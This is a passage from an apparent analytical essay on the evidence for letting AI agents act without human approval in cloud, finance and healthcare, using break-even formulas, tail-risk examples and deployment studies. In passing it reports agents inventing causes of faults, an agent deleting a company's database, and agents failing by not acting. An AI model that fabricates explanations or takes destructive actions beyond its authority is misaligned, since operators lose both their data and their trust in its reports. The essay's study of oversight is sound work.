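Here n is the number of patients and p_t is the threshold. In a hypothetical study from Vickers and colleagues, 10% of the men have dangerous cancer, and a test detects 40% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, the test gives 40 true positives and 90 false ones. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit of using the test is 40 − 90/9 = 30 per 1,000, and the net benefit of doing a biopsy on everyone is 100 − 900/9 = 0. At a threshold of 5%, a missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary biopsies. The net benefit is then about 35 for the test and about 53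 for a biopsy on everyone, so the doctor should skip the test and do the biopsies. Researchers plot the net benefit over a range of thresholds because reasonable patients and doctors differ on which threshold to use.

The method suits agents well if "biopsy" is replaced with "send this case to a person". *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* already uses it that way for a model that reads cell samples. It considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for passing a sample to an expert. The 5% threshold corresponds to treating a missed malignancy as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and the 30% threshold to treating it as about 2.3 times as bad.

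A clinic could likewise ask its clinicians how many renewals they would be willing to check to find one error. If they say 300, the threshold is 1/300, or 0.33%, the same as the break-even rate in the table. The clinic can set this threshold without putting a price on an injury. According to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, doctors usually can't measure the gain from a right decision or the loss from a wrong one, but net benefit requires only the ratio of the two.

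This only partly answers the objection. At $15 per review, 300 reviews cost $4,500, so the clinicians' answer still implies a price. In the biopsy example, both harms fall on the same patient, who can weigh one against the other, but with prescription renewals the clinic pays for the reviews and the patient suffers from the errors. A ratio seems worth using because it is easier to discuss with patients than a dollar figure, but someone still has to decide how much staff time an injury is worth.

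### The average loss and the worst one

The break-even formula uses only the average loss. Suppose every error by one cloud agent costs $200, while one in 1,000 errors by another costs $200,000 and the rest cost nothing. Both agents' errors cost $200 on average, so the formula gives them the same break-even rate, although a small company could survive any single error by the first agent and might go bankrupt from one error by the second.

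The second agent's average is also hard to measure. If it makes ten errors a month, it has an 89% chance of going a year without an expensive one (0.999^120 ≈ 0.89). The company would then estimate L at zero and conclude that review is never worth its cost.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper from operations research, argues that expected performance is a weak guide where the stakes are high, because rare conditions can account for most of the harm to society. It mentions a recall by the driverless-car company Waymo, which a US regulator disclosed in December 2025. A software fault could make the cars pass stopped school buses. Few journeys involve a stopped school bus, so the fault would hardly affect average performance over all journeys.

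Insurers deal with this by charging for the spread of losses as well as the average. The premium formula of Xu and colleagues marks up the expected loss and adds a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. A company that carries its own risk could estimate the cost of an agent's errors in the same way before comparing it with the cost of reviewing them.

### Knight Capital: a deployment error that cost $460 million

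In 2012 an ordinary software deployment mistake caused one of these rare losses at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the regulator, the SEC.

In late July, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had never retested the function.

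On the morning of 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received orders with the flag, started Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

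Knight's staff tried a rollback, a standard remedy for a faulty release, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers had been working correctly, but without the new code they started running Power Peg too. The rollback, which is also the action in the running cloud example, made the loss worse.

Knight's $460 million loss does not include the effects on other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

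Knight's deployment mistake might have caused only a few failed searches on a hotel-booking site, but Knight's servers could spend billions of dollars. A loss of $200 per error therefore depends on the programs an agent has been operating, and may not hold even for the next program in the same company.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have revealed the missed server. Suppose this check costs $100 and catches 90% of missed servers. If L is $460 million, the check pays for itself when at least one deployment in 4 million misses a server and causes a loss of that size. Nobody at Knight would have used that figure beforehand, but in October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. If L is $7.5 million, the check pays for itself when at least one deployment in about 67,500 causes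 such a loss.

The Knight case shows how much one error can cost when software acts faster than people can work out what is happening. Knight's system was conventional software, so the case is not evidence of how often AI agents err. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges (SEC, 2013).

### How much a clean record can show

A company may reply that its agent has never caused a serious loss. The value of that reply depends on the number of actions. If each action has a chance p of causing serious harm, independently of the others, the chance of no serious harm in n actions is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

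(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* explains that the number changes with the confidence level. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6.

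| Harm-free actions | Highest compatible rate of serious harm (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The prescription example assumed that 1% of renewals are wrong and that one in 200 wrong renewals causes a $1 million injury. That is one injury per 20,000 renewals, or an average of $50 per renewal. A record of 1,000 renewals without an injury can't rule out an injury rate 60 times as high, which would cost $3,000 per renewal. The clinic would need about 60,000 renewals without an injury to support the assumed injury rate, and 300,000 to show that injuries cost less than $10 per renewal.

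The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' use of the rule can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The paper adds that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 renewals were for patients with kidney disease, the limit for those patients is 3/50, or 6%.

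The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the harm, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly a trial monitored for side effects. The invented clinic records only 35% of harms, which raises the limit after 1,000 renewals from 0.3% to about 0.86%.

An agent that takes 200 actions a day needs 1,500 days, just over four years, to reach 300,000 actions. A hundred clinics using the same agent could reach that total in 15 days by pooling their records, but their actions would no longer be independent.

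### When many agents share a model

If a hundred clinics use one model, a fault in the model can affect all of them on the same day. Suppose the provider updates the model once a month, and an update occasionally makes the agent ignore a class of drug interactions. For this kind of fault, each update is one trial, however many prescriptions the agent renews between updates. After six clean updates, the 95% upper bound on the rate of faulty updates is 39% (since 0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). Getting that bound below 1% would take about 300 clean updates, or 25 years. A record of 300,000 renewals is still good evidence about errors that arise separately in each case, such as a misread dose.

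Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in a personal capacity, study what such shared faults do to losses. In their basic model, the loss from agent k is:

L_k = a_k × J + ξ_k

J is a shock common to all agents, such as a bad model update. It equals M with a small probability p_sys and is zero otherwise. The factor a_k measures how strongly the shock affects agent k, and averages 1. ξ_k is agent k's separate loss. In a large fleet the separate losses average out, but the shock doesn't, because it affects every agent.

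To measure bad outcomes, they use expected shortfall, which at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Their theorem says that as the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches:

M × p_sys / 0.01 + the average separate loss

Suppose that a shock hitting every agent in a fleet at once has a 0.1% chance of happening and costs $100,000 per agent, and that each agent's independent losses average $20. The average loss per agent is $100 + $20 = $120. In the worst 1% of cases, the average is $10,000 + $20 = $10,020 per agent, and adding agents doesn't reduce this figure. A large fleet with no common shock could have the same average loss of $120, but it would lose only about $120 per agent even in its worst 1% of cases, a difference that comparing average losses would miss.

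In their simulation, a single agent needed a buffer of $2,245 against bad outcomes. The buffer fell to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent when the 256 agents shared a model. The parameters are again invented.

Using different models helps, though perhaps less than hoped. Nagaraj and Lee also model agents that copy one another. If each agent adds half of its peers' average loss to its own, the fleet's average loss doubles. If agents defer to one another more under stress, they can fail together even when no two share a model. Compromised agents may also spread an attack. In a large random network, outbreaks stay small if each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average. At an average of 1.5, an outbreak can reach about 58% of the fleet.

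The paper describes three stylised domains. Coding agents can cause outages, lost data and security flaws, clinical triage agents can harm patients or expose their records, and financial agents can lose money or break market rules. All three domains use the same equations with different labels and parameters. The equations are useful for showing that correlated loss can occur in any domain, including the cloud, but they can't show that one domain is more exposed than another, because that depends on parameters nobody has estimated.

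The theorems also assume some of what a company would most like to know. The fleet result takes the common shock as given and does not estimate how often real models produce one. It also requires the separate losses to be independent and have finite variance, which rules out some distributions with extreme losses.

Another theorem assumes that review never stops an irreversible action. It concludes that only prevention can make irreversible harm acceptable, meaning that the agent must be unable to take the action at all. The paper acknowledges that this conclusion weakens if review can block some of these actions, as it can when a clerk approves a payment before the bank sends it. In the paper's example, irreversible losses average at least about $29,700 in the worst 1% of sessions, against a tolerance of $2,500. If review blocked 90% of these actions, that minimum would fall to about $3,000.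 At 92% it would drop below the tolerance, and the theorem would no longer rule out relying on review.

A high volume of actions is a better reason for prevention than for review. In the same simulation, a reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful actions they review. Even at full review capacity, about 0.066% of sessions end in an irreversible catastrophe, or about 660 a year if there are a million sessions. A payment cap enforced by the bank would prevent the largest losses whether or not a reviewer was paying attention.

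### When waiting costs more than an error

So far, high stakes have counted against autonomy, because a larger L lowers the break-even rate. But a patient who waits for a review may come to harm in the meantime. If waiting costs w per action on average, the break-even rate becomes:

p\* = (c + w) / (d × L)

For prescription renewals, a waiting cost (w) of $30 raises the break-even error rate from 0.33% to 45 / 4,500 = 1%. If waiting for a clinician costs patients more than $30 on average, an agent with a 1% error rate should renew the prescriptions without waiting. Higher stakes often raise w as well as the loss from an error (L), so they don't always favour human approval.

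Sometimes no reviewer is available. Suppose a remote clinic has no clinician until next week, and 2% of patients who run out of tablets suffer harm worth $5,000. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $100 per request. An agent that gets 1% of renewals wrong, at $5,000 per error, has an expected cost of $50. Refusing to use the agent because prescribing is dangerous would therefore double the expected harm.

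Decision-curve analysis treats omission the same way. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving to patients whose risk is above 10%. If it reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%, because a doctor needs less certainty to take an action that does more good.

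Agents can also fail by not acting. Xu and colleagues observe that customer-service agents sometimes fail at a task because their rules prevent them from acting. Measuring autonomy by counting only wrong actions would make such an agent appear perfectly safe.

The harm from waiting varies between domains as much as the harm from errors does. When a website goes down at 3 a.m., every minute until an engineer logs on is expensive, and a failed restart often leaves the site no worse than it was. This is a good reason to let agents act without approval in cloud operations, but it doesn't apply to an invoice due in 30 days, which can wait until morning. Knight Capital would have lost less money by halting trading, and the SEC found that the firm's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

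If the remote clinic has no clinician there to approve a renewal, it may also have nobody to notice a bad reaction, so recovery is less likely and L is higher. If an error costs $12,000 there instead of $5,000, the agent's errors cost $120 per request, and doing nothing is again the better option because it costs $100. The clinic could instead let the agent renew only enough tablets to last until the clinician returns. This would avoid most of the harm from running out and leave less time for a wrong renewal to do damage.

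## What has been shown in each domain

The finance team and clinic in the earlier examples are invented, but real institutions have let software block card payments, make trades and help renew prescriptions, and some have published results. Their tests differ a lot, so a 90% score on simulated outages supports a very different claim from a 90% rate of agreement with doctors.

### Evidence grades and the evaluation ladder

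Zhao and colleagues, in their survey of AI in cloud operations, grade each system by the strongest test that anyone has reported for it.

| Grade | Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None: a concept or design | Someone has worked out how the system could function | Whether it works |
| E1 | Benchmark, often with artificial faults | How accurate the system is compared with others | How it handles natural failures |
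| E2 | Replay of real past incidents | How it does on a realistic mix of cases | How it would do without hindsight |
| E3 | Deployment or user study | People use it | Whether anything improved |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in production | The effect on recovery and on harm | Other actions and other settings |

A grade measures how demanding the test was, so a system that failed a controlled trial in production would have E4 evidence against it. Grades also don't reflect the size of a test, so eleven months of continuous operation and a user study with five incidents both count as E3.

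Each grade applies only to the component tested. If a company runs a data collector in production but has tested its diagnostic model only on past incidents, the evidence for the model remains at E2.

The survey also arranges tests on a ladder with five rungs:

1. Static data, which a model analyses offline.
2. Replay of production incidents.
3. A sandbox, where the agent can use tools and change things without affecting customers.
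4. Shadow mode, where it investigates live incidents but can't change anything.
5. Canary production, where it takes a few reversible actions on a small part of the live system.

The ladder's rule is that "a claim may never be promoted above the highest rung actually evaluated". For example, an agent that repairs every fault in a sandbox has not been shown to repair faults outside it.

A higher rung on the ladder doesn't always mean a higher grade. A sandbox is a rung above replay because the agent has to deal with the effects of its own actions, but its faults are artificial, so a sandbox result is only E1 while a replay result is E2. A company would want both, since replay uses real incidents but doesn't show the effects of the agent's actions.

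Zhao and colleagues devised this scheme for cloud operations, and they did not assign the grades given below to systems in finance and healthcare. The scheme seems to fit those domains fairly well. A hospital, for example, can replay old records, run a model silently alongside its staff, or randomise patients.

### Cloud operations: 22 systems, two of which could change anything

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, using a search that ran to August 2026. They classified each system by what it did in its evaluation, regardless of what its designers intended it to do eventually.

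| Role | Systems | What the system did without a new human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 14 | Summarised, explained or recommended |
| Read-only investigator | 6 | Chose its own queries and changed nothing |
| Supervised operator | 0 | Would have carried out changes that a person had approved |
| Bounded closed loop | 2 | Carried out certain kinds of change by itself |

Of the 22, only STRATUS and Nissist acted, so the other 20 can't supply an autonomy result. The evidence for STRATUS comes from emulated clouds (E1). Nissist turns written troubleshooting guides into steps, executes those that its software supports and hands the rest to the engineer on call. Its evidence comes from a study with 20 engineers and five incidents (E3). Even if Nissist had handled all five perfectly, its true failure rate could be as high as 45%, because a system with that rate would still handle five in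 a row about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. There is less evidence for agents with more authority, and the survey's explanation is plausible. Testing an agent that acts in production exposes production to the agent's errors, whereas an agent that only advises can suggest wrong causes for months at little risk.

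For language-model agents that change live cloud systems, the published evidence in this audit for Premise 1, a low error rate in the source domain, is a small user study and some benchmarks. This record is much weaker than people tend to assume when they propose to transfer it to other domains, so Premise 1 is harder to support than it first looked.

The audit by Zhao and colleagues excluded marketing claims and general coding agents, and it could not include records that companies keep private. Agents evidently change production systems outside the research literature, since one deleted PocketOS's database. A large cloud provider may have years of good internal data, but a finance team would need to see that data, and how the provider identified errors, before relying on it.

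### What the benchmarks add

ITBench is one of the more realistic benchmarks because agents work in live environments on tasks in reliability, cost management and regulatory compliance. Zhao and colleagues call its reported resolution rates low and its coverage of scenarios uneven. Resolution rates may rise as models improve, but even a perfect score would be E1 evidence because testers inject the faults. Injected faults can be cleaner than natural ones, which may develop gradually or overlap.

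ORCA-bench, which sets 1,079 on-call tasks on a live system, also tests whether agents invent explanations. The agents named a made-up cause in up to 40% of cases. This is fairly harmless when an agent only advises, but an agent with write access might act on the made-up cause.

Some early results are now weak evidence of what agents can do, but they help identify where problems may occur. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on routine work with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that customers rent from a cloud provider. The agents used models based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and their success rates ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the agent and the type of task. The agent that typed commands always created new machines successfully but updated existing ones in only 67% of its attempts. One update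 required destroying a machine and building a replacement from a saved copy, and three of the four agents had trouble making the copy. A newer model would probably manage it, but an average over all the tasks would have hidden the agents' difficulty with the one step that recovery depends on.

### Narya: a controlled result with a short list of actions

Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result in the wider literature. It came from Narya, which Microsoft built for its cloud service, Azure, and which does not use a language model. In Azure, many customers' virtual machines share a physical computer, called a host, so a host failure interrupts every virtual machine on it.

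*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which Azure hosts are about to fail and chooses from a short list of actions, such as moving virtual machines to a healthy host or blocking new ones from the suspect host. The earlier practice was to take a fixed action once a severe symptom had appeared. Narya also tries different actions on similar hosts, measures the interruptions that follow and shifts towards whatever works best. Levy and colleagues found that, over 15 months in production, there were 26% fewer interruptions on average than under the old strategy.

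The short list made this experiment possible. If Narya had five actions to choose from and 10,000 hosts about to fail, it could try each action on 2,000 hosts. An agent that writes its own commands may never repeat an action exactly, which would leave no groups of hosts to compare. Engineers can also check every action on a short list beforehand.

But the 26% reduction in interruptions doesn't apply to an agent that is free to attempt unlisted repairs. It also doesn't measure how much harm remains, since a very unreliable service could still have too many interruptions after a 26% reduction. The result concerns a conventional prediction system, so a company that cites it in favour of a language-model agent is applying evidence from one kind of software to another, even if both work in the cloud.

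Microsoft later replaced Narya with a broader system that has been running since 2024. Microsoft's *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* claims that the new system reduced the number of reboots by over 36%. This is the company's own figure, and it covers reboots, whereas Narya's covered interruptions, so the two percentages can't be combined.

### How many cases an E4 result takes

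Cloud operations has an advantage here that has little to do with AI. The number of cases needed for a controlled comparison depends mostly on how common the bad outcome is. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two groups needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the bad outcome without and with the new system. The table assumes the same 26% reduction throughout.

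| Rate without the system | Rate with it | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 0.74% | 20,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 4 million |

The last row uses the injury rate from the prescription example. A hundred clinics that each handle 200 renewals a day would need 400 days to fill both groups, and they would have to notice every injury. Interruptions of failing hosts are far more common, and Azure records them automatically.

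Medical researchers often get round this by measuring something more frequent, such as blood pressure or the number of days a patient went without tablets. They can then achieve an E4 result, but not for the outcome that worries people most.

### Card fraud: autonomy within fixed rules

Software made decisions about people's money long before language models existed. When someone pays by card, a program approves or declines the payment within milliseconds. Hsu and colleagues use this as their example of T4, the tier at which nobody approves actions as they happen. The program can act only within pre-set rules.

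Card-fraud software shows that banks and their customers accept some decisions that no person has approved, but this doesn't settle the question of autonomy in finance. The software makes only a limited decision about a payment that someone else has started. It can't pick a new recipient or change the amount, and a customer whose purchase is wrongly blocked can usually call the bank or use another card. An agent that pays invoices starts the payment itself, after reading documents that strangers wrote and may have forged.

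The feedback is also unusually good. Cardholders dispute payments they don't recognise, though this can take weeks. A declined payment raises the selective labels problem, but the bank can often solve it by messaging the customer to ask whether the purchase was genuine. A bank could get E4 evidence by sending a random share of payments to a new model and comparing fraud losses and wrongly blocked purchases. Hsu and colleagues don't give such figures, so their example is evidence of use (E3).

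The other examples are weaker evidence. One is a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts and escalates anything that involves a restricted security, and another is a loan agent that pauses before each change to the bank's records. Both illustrate the tiers and are not reports of tests (E0). There are also real deployments. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on a platform with more than 125 AI uses in operation, and at DBS the agents that draft credit assessments serve about 1,500 employees. These figures measure how widely the banks use agents, but not how often an agent was wrong or what it could do without approval.

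### Language models that trade

Language models have controlled real money in at least one public trial. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 started a contest called Alpha Arena and gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. All six received the same kind of market data and the same instructions. They placed trades without human approval and could borrow to make larger bets.

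When the contest ended after about two and a half weeks, Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had lost between 31% and 63%. Together, the six models lost over a quarter of the money they started with.

This is E3 evidence. The models traded in a live market, but each had a single account, and no human traders worked under the same rules for comparison. Luck probably explains much of the ranking. If each of the six models had a 50% chance of making a profit, at least two would do so 89% of the time. The models are also a year old, so their losses are a poor guide to how current models would trade.

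Nof1 could lose at most $60,000, however badly the models traded, because that was all it had put into the accounts. Knight Capital's servers had no comparable limit. A company that wants to learn how an agent behaves with authority over money can limit its losses in the same way, to an amount it chooses in advance.

Trading results are of little use to a finance team that wants an agent to pay suppliers, because a reasonable trade can lose money, while a payment to a forged account is always an error. The team needs a record of payments that an agent released without approval, with an independent check of a random sample and any losses left after recovery. US banks have no common supervisory test for producing such a record, because the model-risk guidance of April 2026 doesn't cover agents.

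### Utah's prescription renewals

In a Utah pilot similar to the invented clinic, patients can ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew a prescription. Neither state nor federal law ordinarily permits this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

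The system checks the patient's prescription history and asks about side effects, allergies and whether the drug is still working. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

Early coverage, such as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, described a program in which AI renews prescriptions without a physician's involvement. That is the eventual aim. The state set out three phases in a letter, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026):

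1. A doctor reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI sends the renewal, and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The AI renews prescriptions, and doctors check a random sample.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after it started. Hsu and colleagues would classify this phase as T2 because a person approves every material action. The pilot therefore hadn't produced an autonomy result.

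Accounts of the review requirements differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check 10% of cases in phase 2, while the state's letter seems to require them to review every renewal. Becker's Hospital Review says the launch terms require review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says they require review of the first 250 patients. The second difference could matter a lot because, if there were 20 classes of drug, 250 patients would come to about a dozen per class. A dozen renewals without serious harm would still be consistent with a harm rate as high as 22%, compared with 1.2% for 250 renewals.

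### What the first five months showed

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. The percentages come to roughly the following for every 100 requests.

| Decision | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| and the first doctor wanted more information | 6 |
| The AI passed the request to a doctor | 28 |
| and the doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 19 |
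| and the doctor found it overly cautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the other 9% and in most cases thought the extra information was unnecessary. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the figure to 97%.

The 97% is less persuasive than the 91% because the second doctor didn't re-examine the renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. Two doctors who differ about two-thirds of the queried cases might also differ about some of the approved ones. The results do support the more modest conclusion that doctors disagree about when a renewal needs more information, so a target of 100% agreement would make no sense.

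If the 3% of renewals that neither doctor approved were all counted as errors, the error rate would be nine times the invented clinic's threshold of 1 in 300. But a doctor's request for a recent blood test doesn't necessarily mean that the renewal would do harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that risk ratings in the reports on disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

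The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an independent review. The doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug from another clinic, the AI and the doctor could both approve the renewal, and their shared mistake would count as agreement. The state saw a version of this problem and examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the health record held by the patient's regular provider (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

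None of these figures measures what happened to patients. About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. That is mildly reassuring, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report only bad outcomes it becomes aware of. A patient with a bad reaction may go to an emergency department whose staff have never heard of Doctronic. The state also acknowledged then that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

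The pilot's evidence is E3 and concerns the AI as an adviser to doctors. Phase 2, when the AI would act first, could be much more informative. The state could make the result E4 by randomly assigning patients to the AI or to ordinary renewal and comparing how many in each group run out of tablets or need urgent care.

### A transfer argument inside medicine

Doctronic's evidence before the launch came from a different task. The company told Utah that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review. An urgent-care doctor has to diagnose a new complaint, while a doctor considering a renewal already has a diagnosis and has to decide whether the treatment should continue. Either task could be harder for an AI. The 91% agreement in the pilot isn't strictly comparable with the urgent-care result, but nobody could have predicted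 it from that result.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only afterwards, and in April it asked for an immediate suspension. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the board's argument that a renewal involves reassessing the patient, including possible side effects and new drug interactions. The state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. Both positions seem reasonable, since Phase 1 adds little risk and the board's objection applies mainly to the phases in which the AI would act alone. The state later dropped two drugs from the list.

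### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and approved a pilot in which an AI made by Nolla Health writes new prescriptions. It covers eight acne medicines that patients apply to the skin. Patients scan their face with an app and describe their medical history, and the AI scores the acne and chooses a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages of review:

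- For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription before it goes out.
- For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions and a doctor reviews them weekly.
- After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The AI may act alone after 100 patients, which is too few to rule out serious harm in 3% of patients. The monthly checks are also weak. If the app issued 300 prescriptions in a month and three were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all three about 73% of the time (0.9³). These safeguards would be hard to defend for blood thinners, but they look acceptable for acne creams, because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the medicines are already sold without a prescription.

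Utah approved two other pilots at the same time. August AI will handle refills for stable adults and check each request against outside pharmacy data, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor therapy. Both companies need written approval from the state before reducing human oversight. This condition is sensible because it ties each increase in authority to a decision about the evidence.

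### Older clinical systems, with better evidence

Healthcare has stronger results for systems that do one narrow task. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year, without needing a doctor to interpret the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have more than mild disease, it would miss about 13 and refer about 84 who don't need referral.

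That trial measured accuracy. Wolf and colleagues (2024) later randomised 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination during their clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. This is E4 evidence that autonomous screening gets more patients examined, though it doesn't show that screening saves their sight.

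The Epic sepsis model fared worse. Epic makes record-keeping software for hospitals, and hundreds of them used its model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model could raise an alert but not treat anyone. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At the alert threshold, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all patients.

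On the survey's scale, use in hundreds of hospitals is E3 and a study of old records is E2, but the E2 study was far more informative. It measured the model's accuracy at a particular hospital, while widespread use showed only that hospitals had switched the model on. The grade alone therefore doesn't show how informative the evidence is. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it, so the company came to treat evidence from other hospitals as insufficient even for the same task.

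Self-adjusting insulin pumps are the closest medical equivalent to Narya. A sensor measures the patient's blood sugar every few minutes, and a program changes the flow of insulin without anyone's approval. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomised 168 people with type 1 diabetes to such a system or to a sensor and pump without the automatic control. Over six months, the share of time with blood sugar in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the first group and stayed at 59% in the second.

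The quality of the evidence is more closely related to the type of action than to the domain. Insulin cannot be removed from a patient once it is delivered, and too much can kill, but researchers could still test the insulin pump's autonomy thoroughly because it makes small changes of a single kind and the sensor soon shows their effect. This counts against ranking cloud operations first, finance second and healthcare last. The three E4 results described here all come from narrow systems without a language-model agent.

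| Domain | Action | Authority | Grade | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Protecting virtual machines from failing hosts (Narya) | Acts alone, from a short list | E4 | 26% fewer interruptions than under the earlier strategy |
| Cloud | Following troubleshooting guides (Nissist) | Acts alone on supported steps | E3 | Study with 20 engineers and five incidents |
| Cloud | Repairing faults (STRATUS) | Acts alone, with undo | E1 | Share of emulated faults fixed |
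| Finance | Approving or declining card payments | Acts alone, within fixed rules | E3 | Use only, in the example from Hsu and colleagues |
| Finance | Trading cryptocurrency derivatives (Alpha Arena) | Acts alone, with $10,000 per model | E3 | Profit or loss over two and a half weeks |
| Finance | Drafting credit assessments (DBS) | None: staff use the drafts | E3 | Number of employees served |
| Healthcare | Renewing prescriptions (Doctronic, phase 1) | None: a doctor approves each renewal | E3 | Doctors agreed with 91% of recommended renewals |
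| Healthcare | Warning of sepsis (Epic) | None: staff decide on treatment | E2 | Two-thirds of sepsis patients missed |
| Healthcare | Screening for diabetic eye disease | Refers or clears patients alone | E4 | Eye examinations completed: 100%, against 22% |
| Healthcare | Adjusting insulin | Acts alone, within dose limits | E4 | Time in target range: 71%, against 59% |

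## Whether good behaviour in one domain predicts it in another

Engineers built Narya and insulin pumps for a single job each, so nobody would cite the record of one in support of the other. But the same language model can restart a server, pay an invoice and renew a prescription. If something in the model makes an agent behave well in cloud operations, its record there could be good evidence for premise 2, that its errors will be as rare in other domains.

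### The case for transfer

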